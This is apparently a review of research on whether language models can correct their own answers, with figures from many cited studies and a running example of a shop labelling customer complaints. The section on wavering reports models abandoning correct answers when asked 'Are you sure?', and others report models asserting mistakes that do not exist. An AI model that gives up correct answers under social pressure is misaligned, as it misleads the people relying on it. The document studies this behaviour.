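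The fall to 38.1% implies that GPT-3.5 replaced at least about half of its correct answers with wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options look relevant enough for a model to switch to them when it has just been asked to find problems. The size of the fall also depends on the model version. An earlier release of GPT-3.5 almost always kept its first answer, so it would have shown little harm and little benefit.

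When GPT-3.5 reviewed its own answers on GSM8K, it kept them about three quarters of the time. In one problem where it changed its answer, a man eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. The model first calculated correctly that he spends $75 in 30 days. On review, it reported a mistake that didn't exist and changed the total to $37.50.

Huang and colleagues tried several self-criticism prompts on GSM8K, and none worked. They also argue that choosing a prompt because it raises a benchmark score uses the benchmark's labels as feedback, and that the same effort could go into the opening prompt. This is a good argument about what models can do unaided, but it matters less to the shop, which could tune a checking prompt on a few hundred labelled messages, as long as it puts equal effort into tuning the first prompt before comparing them.

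They compared self-consistency with multi-agent debate, and self-consistency did better with the same number of responses. They had little need to repeat the comparison for single-model criticism, because three calls for criticism and revision usually gave a worse result than the first call alone. Even a vote that didn't improve on the first answer would have been a better use of the extra computation.

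### Finding an error and fixing it

A failed revision doesn't show whether the model failed to find the error or found it but couldn't correct it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. Google's PaLM 2 wrote step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects that people swap. For four of the five, at least three people looked for the first wrong step in each solution. They agreed almost perfectly, so the errors were not subtle. In one solution, for example, the model dropped one of the four words it was sorting. A program marked most of the errors in the fifth task, which involves matching brackets.

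Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, succeeding 52.9% of the time. The models reported errors in error-free solutions more often when the prompt asked for a separate verdict on every step, and especially when it asked for reasoning before each verdict. Tyen and colleagues suspect that this is because each extra verdict is another chance for a false alarm.

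To test whether PaLM 2 could fix errors, they gave it the true location of the first one. The model had up to eight attempts to replace the faulty step with a different one, then completed the solution from there. As a control, they repeated this with randomly chosen locations.

| Task | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location |
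|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Knowing the location clearly helped, and Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding errors is the main bottleneck. "Can correct them" is still a generous summary, since between 56% and 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong. The model also only retried one step in the right place, so the experiment didn't test whether it could understand a written criticism and act on it. The figures for right answers that became wrong are rough, because most tasks had only 45 solutions with a right answer.

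Tyen and colleagues also simulated checkers of varying accuracy. On most tasks, the recovery rate exceeded the harm rate once the checker located errors correctly about 60–70% of the time, which is more often than GPT-4 did overall. For each of five tasks, they also trained a small model to locate errors using the other four tasks, then tested it on the remaining one. It beat the much larger PaLM 2, given an ordinary prompt, on four of the five tasks, but it located only 6–38% of the errors, too few to make revision worthwhile.

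Newer models are much better at finding these errors. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, gave the same puzzles to reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 located between 64% and 92% of errors, depending on the task, compared with 17–62% for GPT-4 when it read each solution as a whole. A comparison of two versions of one Qwen3 model suggests that training to reason accounts for part of the improvement. On word sorting, the reasoning version scored 51% and the ordinary version 3%, although both scored 76% on arithmetic.

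### Shared beliefs

The simplest explanation for missed errors is that the checker believes the same things as the answerer. Recall that the shop's model labels messages like the one about the double charge correctly only 20% of the time and otherwise answers "delivery". Suppose that the checker is the same model taking a fresh look, and that the reviser adopts whichever label the checker prefers. A wrong "delivery" then has a 20% chance of becoming "billing", while a right "billing" has an 80% chance of becoming "delivery". The recovery rate is 20%, the harm rate is 80%, and

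change in accuracy = 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

The same happens at any starting accuracy p, because (1 − p) × p − p × (1 − p) is always zero. A second look that only repeats the first uses extra computation without changing average accuracy. Self-criticism can help only if checking an answer involves something that producing it did not, such as putting a solution back into the equation.

A model criticising its own answer differs from a real checker because it reads the first answer before judging. ChatGPT's uncritical feedback on mathematics suggests that a persuasive explanation may make the model more likely to agree.

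### The self-correction blind spot

Some errors go uncorrected even though the model knows better. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and let the model continue. The errors ranged from wrong answers to trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 = 3, to mistakes in long mathematical solutions. Tsui defines the blind spot as

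1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's accuracy when an error appears to be its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% when it appears to be its own has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80 = 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models must already have had the knowledge to correct many of these mistakes.

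Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Words such as "wait" and "however" often introduce a correction, but the typical response in ordinary instruction data contains none of them. In two data sets generated by reasoning models, the median response contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of those data sets reduced its blind spot by 76%.

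These large effects concern errors that somebody else inserted. When Tsui presented models' own mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They may have missed the rest because of shared beliefs or ignorance, and the experiment can't distinguish between these. Either way, presenting an answer as someone else's seems to help models catch about one in ten of their own errors at best. The multi-agent form already does this, since its checker receives the answer in the user's message.

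Reasoning models show a similar contrast between inserted and natural errors. von Recum and colleagues inserted false facts, wrong steps or irrelevant text into correct chains of thought from nine models, and the models usually still reached the right answer. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" helped them recover, and paraphrasing that removed these expressions lowered accuracy. But all nine models could solve every problem, so an inserted error contradicted something the model could work out for itself. The models that Kang and colleagues studied rarely corrected anything when they re-examined their own unaltered reasoning.

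### Wavering under a request to reconsider

Asking a model to check its answer can also make it change the answer without finding an error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, asked models 3,270 yes/no questions from BoolQ and followed each answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." The first three columns of figures come from their results, and the recovery rates are calculated from those columns using the accuracy identity.

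| Model | First accuracy | Accuracy after the challenge | Harm rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.7% | 78.1% | 7.9% | about 23% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 11.3% | about 29% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.6% | 62.5% | 34.0% | about 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 58.8% | about 68% |

Llama was almost as likely to reverse a right answer as a wrong one, and its final accuracy was about the same as flipping a coin. DeepSeek-R1 was nearly three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. It still lost accuracy because it started above roughly 75%, the level at which its corrections and new errors would have balanced. This is one reason to decide first whether an answer needs revising. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the challenge for ten rounds, GPT-3.5-turbo changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions.

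They then decoded which answer each layer of the Llama models favoured. In Llama-3-8B, "Are you sure?" produced nearly the same pattern as "You are wrong." They also removed parts of the prompt to measure how much each contributed to the final answer. When a model changed a correct answer, the challenge had usually contributed more than the original question. Repeating the question after the challenge reduced the failures.

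However, "Are you sure?" is an unusually leading question. People mostly ask it when they have doubts, so a model trained on human conversation may reasonably treat it as evidence of a mistake. Zhang and colleagues got similar results from four other published prompts, but a checker told to stay neutral and name a specific error could well waver less.

### Where self-criticism has worked

More recent results are better, though they vary with the method. Tie and colleagues found that Self-Refine raised average accuracy across several models from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA and from 75.1% to 81.8% on the MATH competition problems. Chain-of-Verification, in which a model checks its draft by writing and answering questions about it, produced similar gains. RCI, a simpler method whose prompts Huang and colleagues had adapted, lowered the score on four of seven tests.

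With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three hard tests, Chain-of-Verification corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and changed 7.5% of right ones to wrong. At those rates, it would raise the accuracy of any model that starts below about 84%.

Much of the gain on GPQA probably came from weak first answers. GPT-4o started at 22.5%, while Li, Feng and colleagues measured 41.1% for the smaller GPT-4o mini with a single answer. A fairer comparison might be with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. It scored 92.0% on GSM8K without any revision, slightly more than Self-Refine's 91.7%. Tie and colleagues call chain-of-thought competitive in accuracy and efficiency, but it beat their basic prompt on only two of the seven tests. They did not include a vote among several answers. DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, scored about the same on most tests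 with or without self-correction.

The strongest evidence comes from logical satisfiability, or SAT, where Stav and colleagues found that revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average. A SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A is true or B is false", and the model must choose values that make every clause true. Their example has 19 variables and 40 clauses. Checking values does not require the search needed to find them. Unlike in the shared-beliefs example, a model can therefore be poor at finding an answer and still reliable at checking it.

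| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | BBEH multiple choice, first answer | BBEH multiple choice, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 27.8% | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 35.0% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 39.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 42.0% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 84.0% | 85.1% |

All five SAT gains are statistically significant. On multiple choice and on the expert-level HLE questions, only DeepSeek and Flash Lite improved significantly. The one clear failure in the word games was in Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns and scored lower as a result.

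Differences between the prompts complicate the comparison. For BBEH, the opening prompt asked for a bare letter or a short answer, while the revision prompt allowed the model to think step by step. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reasoning that the first prompt discouraged. For SAT, the opening prompt required all clauses to hold, but only the revision prompt told the model to check each one in turn. Stav and colleagues didn't test self-consistency, so it isn't clear that revision was the best use of the extra calls.

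To test whether ease of checking explains the gains, the researchers had two language models rate each BBEH task from 1 to 100 for how easily someone could verify an answer. These ratings correlated with the average gain at ρ = 0.65, where 1 would mean the two rankings match perfectly. The amount of reasoning a task requires also correlated with the gain, at ρ = 0.54. These are rough estimates because there were only 23 tasks, and the link with ease of checking was significant for three of the five models individually. One exception was logic-grid puzzles, which gained the most, 16.2 points, despite a rating of only 36 for ease of checking.

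Tasks that scored low on both ratings gained almost nothing or lost accuracy. Accuracy fell by 4.3 points on film recommendation and by 3.4 on sarcasm detection. The shop's task is more like sarcasm detection than SAT, because the model has to judge what a customer is complaining about and has no list of clauses to check the label against.

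## What the feedback says: verdicts, locations, explanations and examples

A model that can't find its own mistake may still correct it with outside feedback. This feedback can range from one word to a full explanation. The table shows five kinds, using the shop's message about the parcel and the double charge, which the model has labelled "delivery".

| Kind of feedback | Example from the shop | Possible sources |
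|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Delivery" is wrong. | Answer key, program, trained checker, person |
| Place of the error | The mistake is in the words "because the customer writes about a parcel". | Model trained to score each step, program, person |
| Explanation | The customer mentions the parcel but complains about a charge. | The same model, a stronger model, trained checker, person |
| Tool's result | The customer's account shows two charges. | Database, search engine, code interpreter |
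| Solved example | "The courier was quick, but the invoice is wrong" belongs under billing. | Labelled data |

The list is ordered roughly from least to most content, but the kinds overlap. An explanation usually implies a verdict, but a tool's result may not. For example, two charges on an account don't prove that "delivery" is wrong, so the model has to draw that conclusion itself.

### What a verdict is worth

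The verdict "wrong" rules out one answer, so its value depends on how many others remain. With two labels, it gives the answer away. With 41, it leaves 40. If a model with first accuracy a guesses at random among the remaining labels, and there are k labels in total, then

gain = (1 − a) / (k − 1).

If a model with 75% accuracy is told truthfully which of its answers are wrong and guesses once at random among the remaining labels, its accuracy rises by 25 points with two labels, 6.25 points with five and 0.6 points with 41. A larger gain under oracle labels may only mean that the model gave its second choice. If the second choice is right for 60% of its errors, accuracy rises by 15 points without the model learning anything about what went wrong.

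Real verifiers also make mistakes. Suppose a verifier flags a share d of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones, and the model changes every answer that the verifier flags. If a changed wrong answer comes out right with probability r, the recovery rate is d × r and the harm rate is f, so

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × d × r − a × f.

If a verifier flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and the same model guesses at random after each flag, accuracy rises by 12.5 points with two labels but falls by 2.5 points with five and by 7 with 41. A verifier this good can still lower accuracy if the model has no way to tell which other label is correct.

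With two labels, the revised answer is right exactly when the verdict is right, so the final accuracy equals the verifier's accuracy, here 87.5%.

### When a verdict is enough

Puzzles and planning problems have so many possible answers that ruling out one of them barely helps. A verdict can still serve as a filter if the model keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) measured how much detailed feedback adds to this filtering. It avoided multiple-choice questions because a model can solve those just by not repeating rejected answers.

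GPT-4 attempted four tasks. In the Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points matched. In Blocksworld, it had to plan a series of moves to rearrange stacked blocks. Mystery Blocksworld was the same kind of problem with the names disguised. An ordinary program could reliably check any answer to these tasks.

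GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds and received all its earlier attempts as input. Depending on the version, the program returned a verdict alone, the first error or every error. In the resampling version, GPT-4 received no feedback, and the researchers repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. The table shows how many of 100 problems GPT-4 solved.

| Task | One answer | GPT-4 as its own checker | Verdict | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
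|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Outside Blocksworld, the level of detail in the feedback changed the result by at most four problems, which could easily be chance. Fifteen fresh attempts did about as well as feedback on graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, and somewhat worse on the Game of 24. They also used fewer tokens, because the prompt doesn't grow with each round. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from having enough guesses and a reliable verifier.

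Blocksworld is a clear exception, although the paper gives it little attention. Feedback that identified the first impossible move and the condition it violated raised the score from 60 to 87, well above what even 25 fresh attempts achieved. The same kind of feedback didn't help in Mystery Blocksworld, perhaps because GPT-4 could make little sense of a rule that the action "succumb" requires "pain".

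The reliability of the feedback mattered more than its detail. When GPT-4 replaced the program as the checker, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and the number of solved problems fell from 16 to 2. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected only 24 of 155 correct plans, and checking its own work improved its results.

Filtering suits tasks in which a program can check an answer without already knowing it. The shop has no such program.

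### Where the error is

Tyen and colleagues found that giving a model the true location of an error helps the model fix it. In practice, a system has to estimate that location. *MAGICORE* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) used a process reward model, which is trained separately and scores each step of a solution. Llama-3-8B turned the scores into written criticism and used it to revise its solution. To test the value of the scores, the researchers changed them and kept the rest of the system the same.

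| Basis for the criticism | MMLU mathematics | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No scores | 65.9% | 44.4% |
| Random step scores | 66.4% | 43.8% |
| One score for the whole solution | 66.8% | 45.2% |
| Real step scores | 67.3% | 46.0% |

Criticism based on real step scores did best on both tests, but this is weak evidence that location helps. Real scores beat random ones by only 11 of the 500 MATH problems, and on MMLU, criticism based on random scores did slightly better than criticism without scores. All four versions also used reward models to decide which problems to revise, so even the version without scores in its criticism relied on outside feedback.

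### Why it is wrong and what to do instead

Explanations made a larger difference in programming. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) took 40 programs by GPT-4 that had failed their tests. For each program, they collected two explanations of the faults from a group of 16 recruits and had GPT-4 write two of its own. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs for each explanation. Every program had failed, so the verdict was the same throughout and only the explanation varied.

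GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time when it used its own explanations and 52.6% of the time when it used human ones. The relative advantage of human explanations grew with difficulty. They raised the pass rate from 42.6% to 62.2% on introductory problems and from 3.7% to 14.7% on competition problems.

Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 written by people. People also suggested large changes to the approach somewhat more often, and sometimes admitted to being unsure, which GPT-4 never did. Only two of the human explanations contained code for GPT-4 to copy. Accuracy is probably the main reason for the difference, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from those of the other factors.

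A stronger model can also provide a better explanation. GPT-3.5 repaired its programs more successfully with GPT-4's explanations than with its own, and it did better this way than by writing the same number of programs from scratch. When a model explained its own faults, repair had little or no advantage over fresh attempts. Ten GPT-4 programs with one repair each had a pass rate 5% higher, in relative terms, than 20 fresh programs, but two programs with ten repairs each did 3% worse than 22 fresh ones. The tests reliably filtered the programs in every case, so only a good explanation could improve the results.

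An explanation can describe the fault, propose a remedy or do both. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) compared these options on questions that require combining facts from several passages. A separately trained checker read each reasoning step as the model produced it and returned a diagnosis, guidance on how to continue, or both. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 66.6% without a checker, 77.9% with the diagnosis alone and 85.4% with the guidance alone. Adding the diagnosis to the guidance made no difference for Llama and added less than a point for two other models.

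Guidance may work so well because it contains part of the answer. The checker had the same passages as the answering model and was trained on 11,500 examples. Llama and the two other models started up to 14 points apart but finished within a point of one another with both kinds of message, as one would expect if the checker were doing much of the reasoning. This possibility makes the result weaker evidence that models can use criticism, though it doesn't matter to someone who only wants correct answers.

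### Evidence from tools

A search engine or code interpreter can supply facts that the model lacks. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT check its answers to factual questions with Google and its solutions to mathematics problems by running them as programs. They also ran the loop without the tools, and again with oracle labels so that ChatGPT revised only the wrong answers. The first three tests in the table are factual and the last three are mathematical, including TabMWP, which consists of problems about tables.

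| Test | First answer | Revised without tool | Revised with tool | With tool, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% | 69.6% |
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% | 80.9% |
| HotpotQA | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% | 44.3% |
| GSM8K | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% | 83.9% |
| SVAMP | 82.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% | 89.0% |
| TabMWP | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% | 94.0% |

On the factual questions, most of the gain depended on the search engine. In mathematics, ChatGPT scored only one or two points higher with the interpreter than without it. A likely reason is that running a program shows whether it crashes and what number it prints, but not whether that number answers the question.

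The last column shows that adding a true verdict to a tool's result gains four to eight points. Here, the tool's evidence helps the model correct wrong answers, and the verdict keeps it from changing right ones needlessly.

The factual comparison unfairly favors the revision, because only the revision could use the search engine. Gou and colleagues partly addressed this by also revising answers that ChatGPT had written with the help of searches. Revision raised the scores of these answers from 52.0% to 60.4% on AmbigNQ and from 63.7% to 75.5% on TriviaQA, but lowered them from 39.1% to 37.9% on HotpotQA. Most of the TriviaQA gain made up for an earlier loss, since ChatGPT had scored 72.9% without searching.

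Feedback can also give both the location of an error and evidence about it. In *FACTCORRECTOR*, Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) split a long answer into single claims, searched for evidence on each, and estimated how likely each was to be true. The model then received the doubtful claims and the evidence related to the false ones. On a set of everyday questions, the share of supported claims rose by an average of 21 percentage points across four models. It rose by 17 points when the models corrected the answers from their own knowledge, so the detailed feedback added about four points.

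Those scores came from the same fact-checking system that supplied the feedback, which favours the method. A test on 100 true claims is more convincing because a different model judged the results. An ideal procedure would have left every claim alone. Three models working from their own knowledge preserved the meaning of only 17–30% of the claims, compared with 60–87% when they received the evidence. Evidence seems at least as useful for preventing bad changes as for prompting good ones.

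### Looking for the wrong kind of error

A checker usually finds only the kinds of error that its instructions or training cover. Suppose the shop's model answers, "Delivery, because the customer writes about a parcel that came on Tuesday." A checker that looks for contradictions finds none, because the label fits the reason. A fact-checker confirms that the parcel came on Tuesday. Both would approve the answer while working as intended.

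Here the feedback objective doesn't match the task. The model wrongly treated the parcel as the subject of the complaint, so the checker needs to work out what the customer wants the shop to put right. Labelling tasks are especially prone to this problem because a model can nearly always write a coherent explanation for a wrong label.

Kwon and colleagues measured a mild form of the mismatch. They trained their checker on several types of error, including circular reasoning, claims the passages don't support, and wrongly stated relations between things. When they removed one of these types from its training, the answering models' accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.6 points. Some of that loss may be due to having fewer training examples.

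Knowing what to look for can have a much larger effect. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 problems, from law essays to mathematics, each with a checklist of about ten yes/no items. An answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged it to satisfy every item. Models could revise their first answer up to four times. In one version they received no guidance, in another they received the whole checklist but no verdicts, and in a third they were told which items their answer had failed.

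| Model | First answer | Revised without guidance | With the whole checklist | With the failed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |

The whole checklist specifies what to look for but not whether anything is wrong. Both models scored about 44 points higher with it than with unguided revision, and about another 20 points higher when the feedback identified which items had failed. Unguided revision changed the scores of all 34 models by less than three points in either direction, including reasoning models such as GPT-5, which went from 27.5% to 29.1%.

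These gains are larger than most users could expect. Lee and colleagues reviewed the checklists by hand after using language models to write most of them from reference answers, so an item can reveal part of the solution. The opening prompt also omitted the checklist, so the first answers were probably much weaker than they could have been.

A further experiment is less open to this objection. The researchers disclosed only half of the items and tracked the models' progress on both halves. Models corrected most of the faults the feedback mentioned but made little progress on the rest.

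### Feedback about a habit

Feedback can also describe how a model tends to go wrong across many answers, rather than in a single one. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) did this for GPT-5-mini, which was judging whether individual steps in mathematical solutions were sound. The model was too strict, approving 83.1% of the steps, while human experts had approved 91.3%.

The researchers wrote a message that included this comparison, listed the types of step that GPT-5-mini judged most harshly, such as computations, and noted that it grew stricter towards the end of a solution. GPT-5-mini then regraded 1,000 other steps with the message in its prompt. Its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%, and the gap between its approval rate and the experts' shrank from 7.8 points to 0.9.

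They then tested each part of the message separately, with four runs of each version. The overall approval rates alone worked about as well as the complete message, raising accuracy by roughly five to six points over grading again without feedback. The breakdown by type of step worked equally well, but the remark about later steps was less effective. Once the feedback showed that GPT-5-mini was too strict, the other details did not measurably improve its accuracy.

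The improvement came mostly from GPT-5-mini grading less strictly. On a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%. A grader that approved every step would have scored 91.6% on the full test without catching any errors. Still, the second grading did more than approve extra steps at random. It halved the number of sound steps rejected and caught about as many unsound ones as before. Random changes that matched the experts' approval rates also raised accuracy, but they lost many of the correct rejections.

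This kind of feedback can't give a model a skill it lacks. Murugaboopathy and colleagues found that accuracy on a set of logic problems fell from 94.4% to 94.0%. They recommend checking the effect on a fresh labelled sample and discarding the new grades if the gap hasn't narrowed.

The shop could use the same method on the model's bias towards "delivery". It could calculate from a few hundred labelled messages that the model assigns this label to, say, 45% of messages when the true share is 30%, and put both figures in the prompt. The model would probably choose "delivery" less often, but the figures would not help it tell a complaint about a parcel from a complaint about a charge.

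## How models act on feedback that is correct

If the shop's checker correctly reports that the customer mentions a parcel but is complaining about a charge, the model still has to use that feedback to choose a new label. Whether it succeeds depends partly on what else is in its prompt.

### Four ways to use the same feedback

| Correction manner | What the second prompt contains | What may lead back to "delivery" |
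|---|---|---|
| Edit the draft | Customer's message, demonstrations, old answer, criticism | The old answer and its rationale, most of which an edit leaves standing |
| Answer afresh with the criticism | Customer's message, demonstrations, criticism and often the old answer | The old answer, or any part of it that the criticism repeats |
| Answer afresh without the old answer | Customer's message and the original demonstrations | The same prompt that produced "delivery" the first time |
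| Replace the demonstrations | Customer's message and new demonstrations | The word "parcel" and the model's own bias |

Editing makes sense for an essay or a program, where most of the draft may be worth keeping, but a one-word label has no part to keep. Answering again from the original prompt removes the old answer but also discards the criticism. The shop's model labels messages like this one correctly 20% of the time, so a new attempt has the same 20% chance of being right. Giving the model new demonstrations, as Li, Miao and colleagues do for relation extraction, can change that probability without showing the model its mistake.

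### The pull of the old answer

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how a wrong draft in the prompt affects a model's next answer. They chose questions that strong open models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, then put one or two of the wrong solutions into the prompt. The models had to check each draft before writing their own solution. The table shows accuracy on two multiple-choice tests.

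| Model | GPQA, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | MMLU, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2% | 35.7% | 31.9% | 67.6% | 42.3% | 31.6% |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8% | 49.4% | 37.2% | 67.3% | 32.7% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 34.2% | 23.3% | 70.6% | 40.5% | 22.0% |

Two wrong drafts lowered these models' accuracy by 26 to 49 points. The effect in everyday use is probably smaller, since every draft in this test was wrong and models already answered these questions inconsistently. Correct drafts generally raised accuracy.

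Telling the models that the draft was wrong removed the effect only on MMLU. Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to find out what the models were taking from the drafts. A solution to this puzzle can be drawn as a tree of arithmetic operations, so they could count the changes needed to turn one solution into another. After reading a wrong draft, the models wrote solutions that were closer to it than the ones they wrote without it, even when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong.

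Another approach is to clean up the draft. In the better version tested, the model planned a solution from scratch and then kept only the draft steps it judged correct and useful. This raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on GPQA from 35.7% to 54.9%, but the model scored 58.2% with no draft. Across three tests and six models, having no draft gave a higher score than the cleaned-up draft in 13 of 18 comparisons. If a checker has already established that an answer is wrong, deleting it is often better than cleaning it up.

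A person can also correct an error by editing the model's response directly. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Place Feedback*, where the model continued from the edited text. This worked better than ordinary written feedback on five reasoning benchmarks and used fewer tokens. The advantage may come partly from extra information, because someone who rewrites a faulty step supplies the correct one, while a comment may only describe the fault.

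A model keeps the tendencies that produced its old answer even when that answer is removed. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared how people and models revise one another's answers. When models revised other models' predictions of IMDb ratings, the predictions almost always got worse. Models mostly improved people's predictions, but those were less accurate to begin with, so moving them towards the models' usual estimates helped. The models seem to have produced their own answers again instead of looking for errors. Human revisers rarely made either kind of prediction worse.

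### Feedback from a source that knows the answer

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested how far good feedback could take a model. The model answered a question and, if it was wrong, received feedback and tried again, up to ten times. Its prompt contained every earlier answer and all the feedback so far. The researchers compared three grades of feedback:

- a bare statement that the answer was wrong
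- an analysis by the same model, which for this step could see the correct answer and, where available, a full solution
- an analysis by GPT-4.1 mini, with access to the same information

A filter masked the final answer wherever it appeared in the feedback. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. They attempted nine tasks: two sets of mathematics problems, two sets of factual questions, three multiple-choice tests, and two kinds of five-digit multiplication.

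The researchers compared each score with a target, the accuracy a model would reach if it acted on all the sound feedback. The target could be below 100% because some of the feedback was faulty. Every model levelled off below its target, usually after rapid progress in the first two to four rounds. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, even the best models finished 15–25% short, or roughly five to seven problems. On GPQA they finished 3–8% short. No model exceeded 20% accuracy on one of the multiplication tasks, which required treating ordinary-looking numbers as hexadecimal (base 16).

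Better feedback helped. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA with GPT-4.1 mini's analysis, compared with about 47% and 86% with the verdict alone.

Each GPQA question has four options, so a model that avoided the rejected ones would reach the right answer by its fourth attempt. Maverick had more than four attempts and still missed about 14% of the questions when it received only verdicts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues noticed that models often kept returning to one or two options on the other multiple-choice tests too. For a task with few labels, such as the shop's, a program could remove each rejected label from the list.

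The researchers then had o4-mini classify the questions that the two Claude versions never solved. Depending on the test and version, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was sound but the model failed to use it. Human annotators agreed with its classifications in 96% of the cases they checked. Resistance is a broad category that may include cases where a model accepts that a step in a hard AIME problem is wrong but cannot find the right one.

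Some cases may also reflect a faulty answer key. In one MMLU example, Llama 4 Scout named wheat as the crop that began the Third Agricultural Revolution (the Green Revolution) and cited Norman Borlaug's work. The feedback hinted at a different cereal without naming it, and Scout answered "wheat" again. Many accounts credit Borlaug's wheat with starting the Green Revolution, so keeping the answer was arguably reasonable.

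Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested possible reasons why models fail to improve after correct feedback, and mostly ruled them out. A model's confidence in its first answer, measured by the average probability of its tokens, didn't predict whether it would improve. The popularity of the people and things in a question, measured by Wikipedia page views, didn't predict it either. The number of reasoning steps a problem required had little effect, and different models got stuck on different questions.

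Researchers tested two remedies on the Llama 4 models. Making the output more random with each round barely helped, because the models produced more varied answers without finding the right ones. Adding a filter worked better. The model wrote 25 answers, and a program picked one at random from those the model had not already tried. Scores rose on every type of task but stayed below the target. Neither remedy removed the old answers from the prompt, although Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that those answers may be part of the problem.

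### Exact reports of every violation

Written feedback can be vague even when its author knows the answer. Jiang, Liu and colleagues avoided this by using tasks whose requirements a program can fully check. Each of their 19 models attempted 480 length tasks, 480 wording tasks and 480 sentence tasks. Length tasks required an exact number of words and certain phrases. Wording tasks required particular words, often in set positions. Sentence tasks required a set number of sentences and either banned certain words or limited sentence length.

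For a length task, the program's report listed the current and required word counts, the number of words to add or delete, and any missing phrases. The table shows the share of cases whose first draft met every requirement and the share solved within eight revisions.

| Model | Length | Wording | Sentences | Average after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% → 99.6% | 71.9% → 99.8% | 96.5% → 100% | 99.8% |
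| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% → 99.0% | 52.9% → 98.8% | 98.5% → 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% → 96.2% | 51.3% → 82.3% | 96.9% → 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% → 79.4% | 33.3% → 50.8% | 71.3% → 97.3% | 75.8% |
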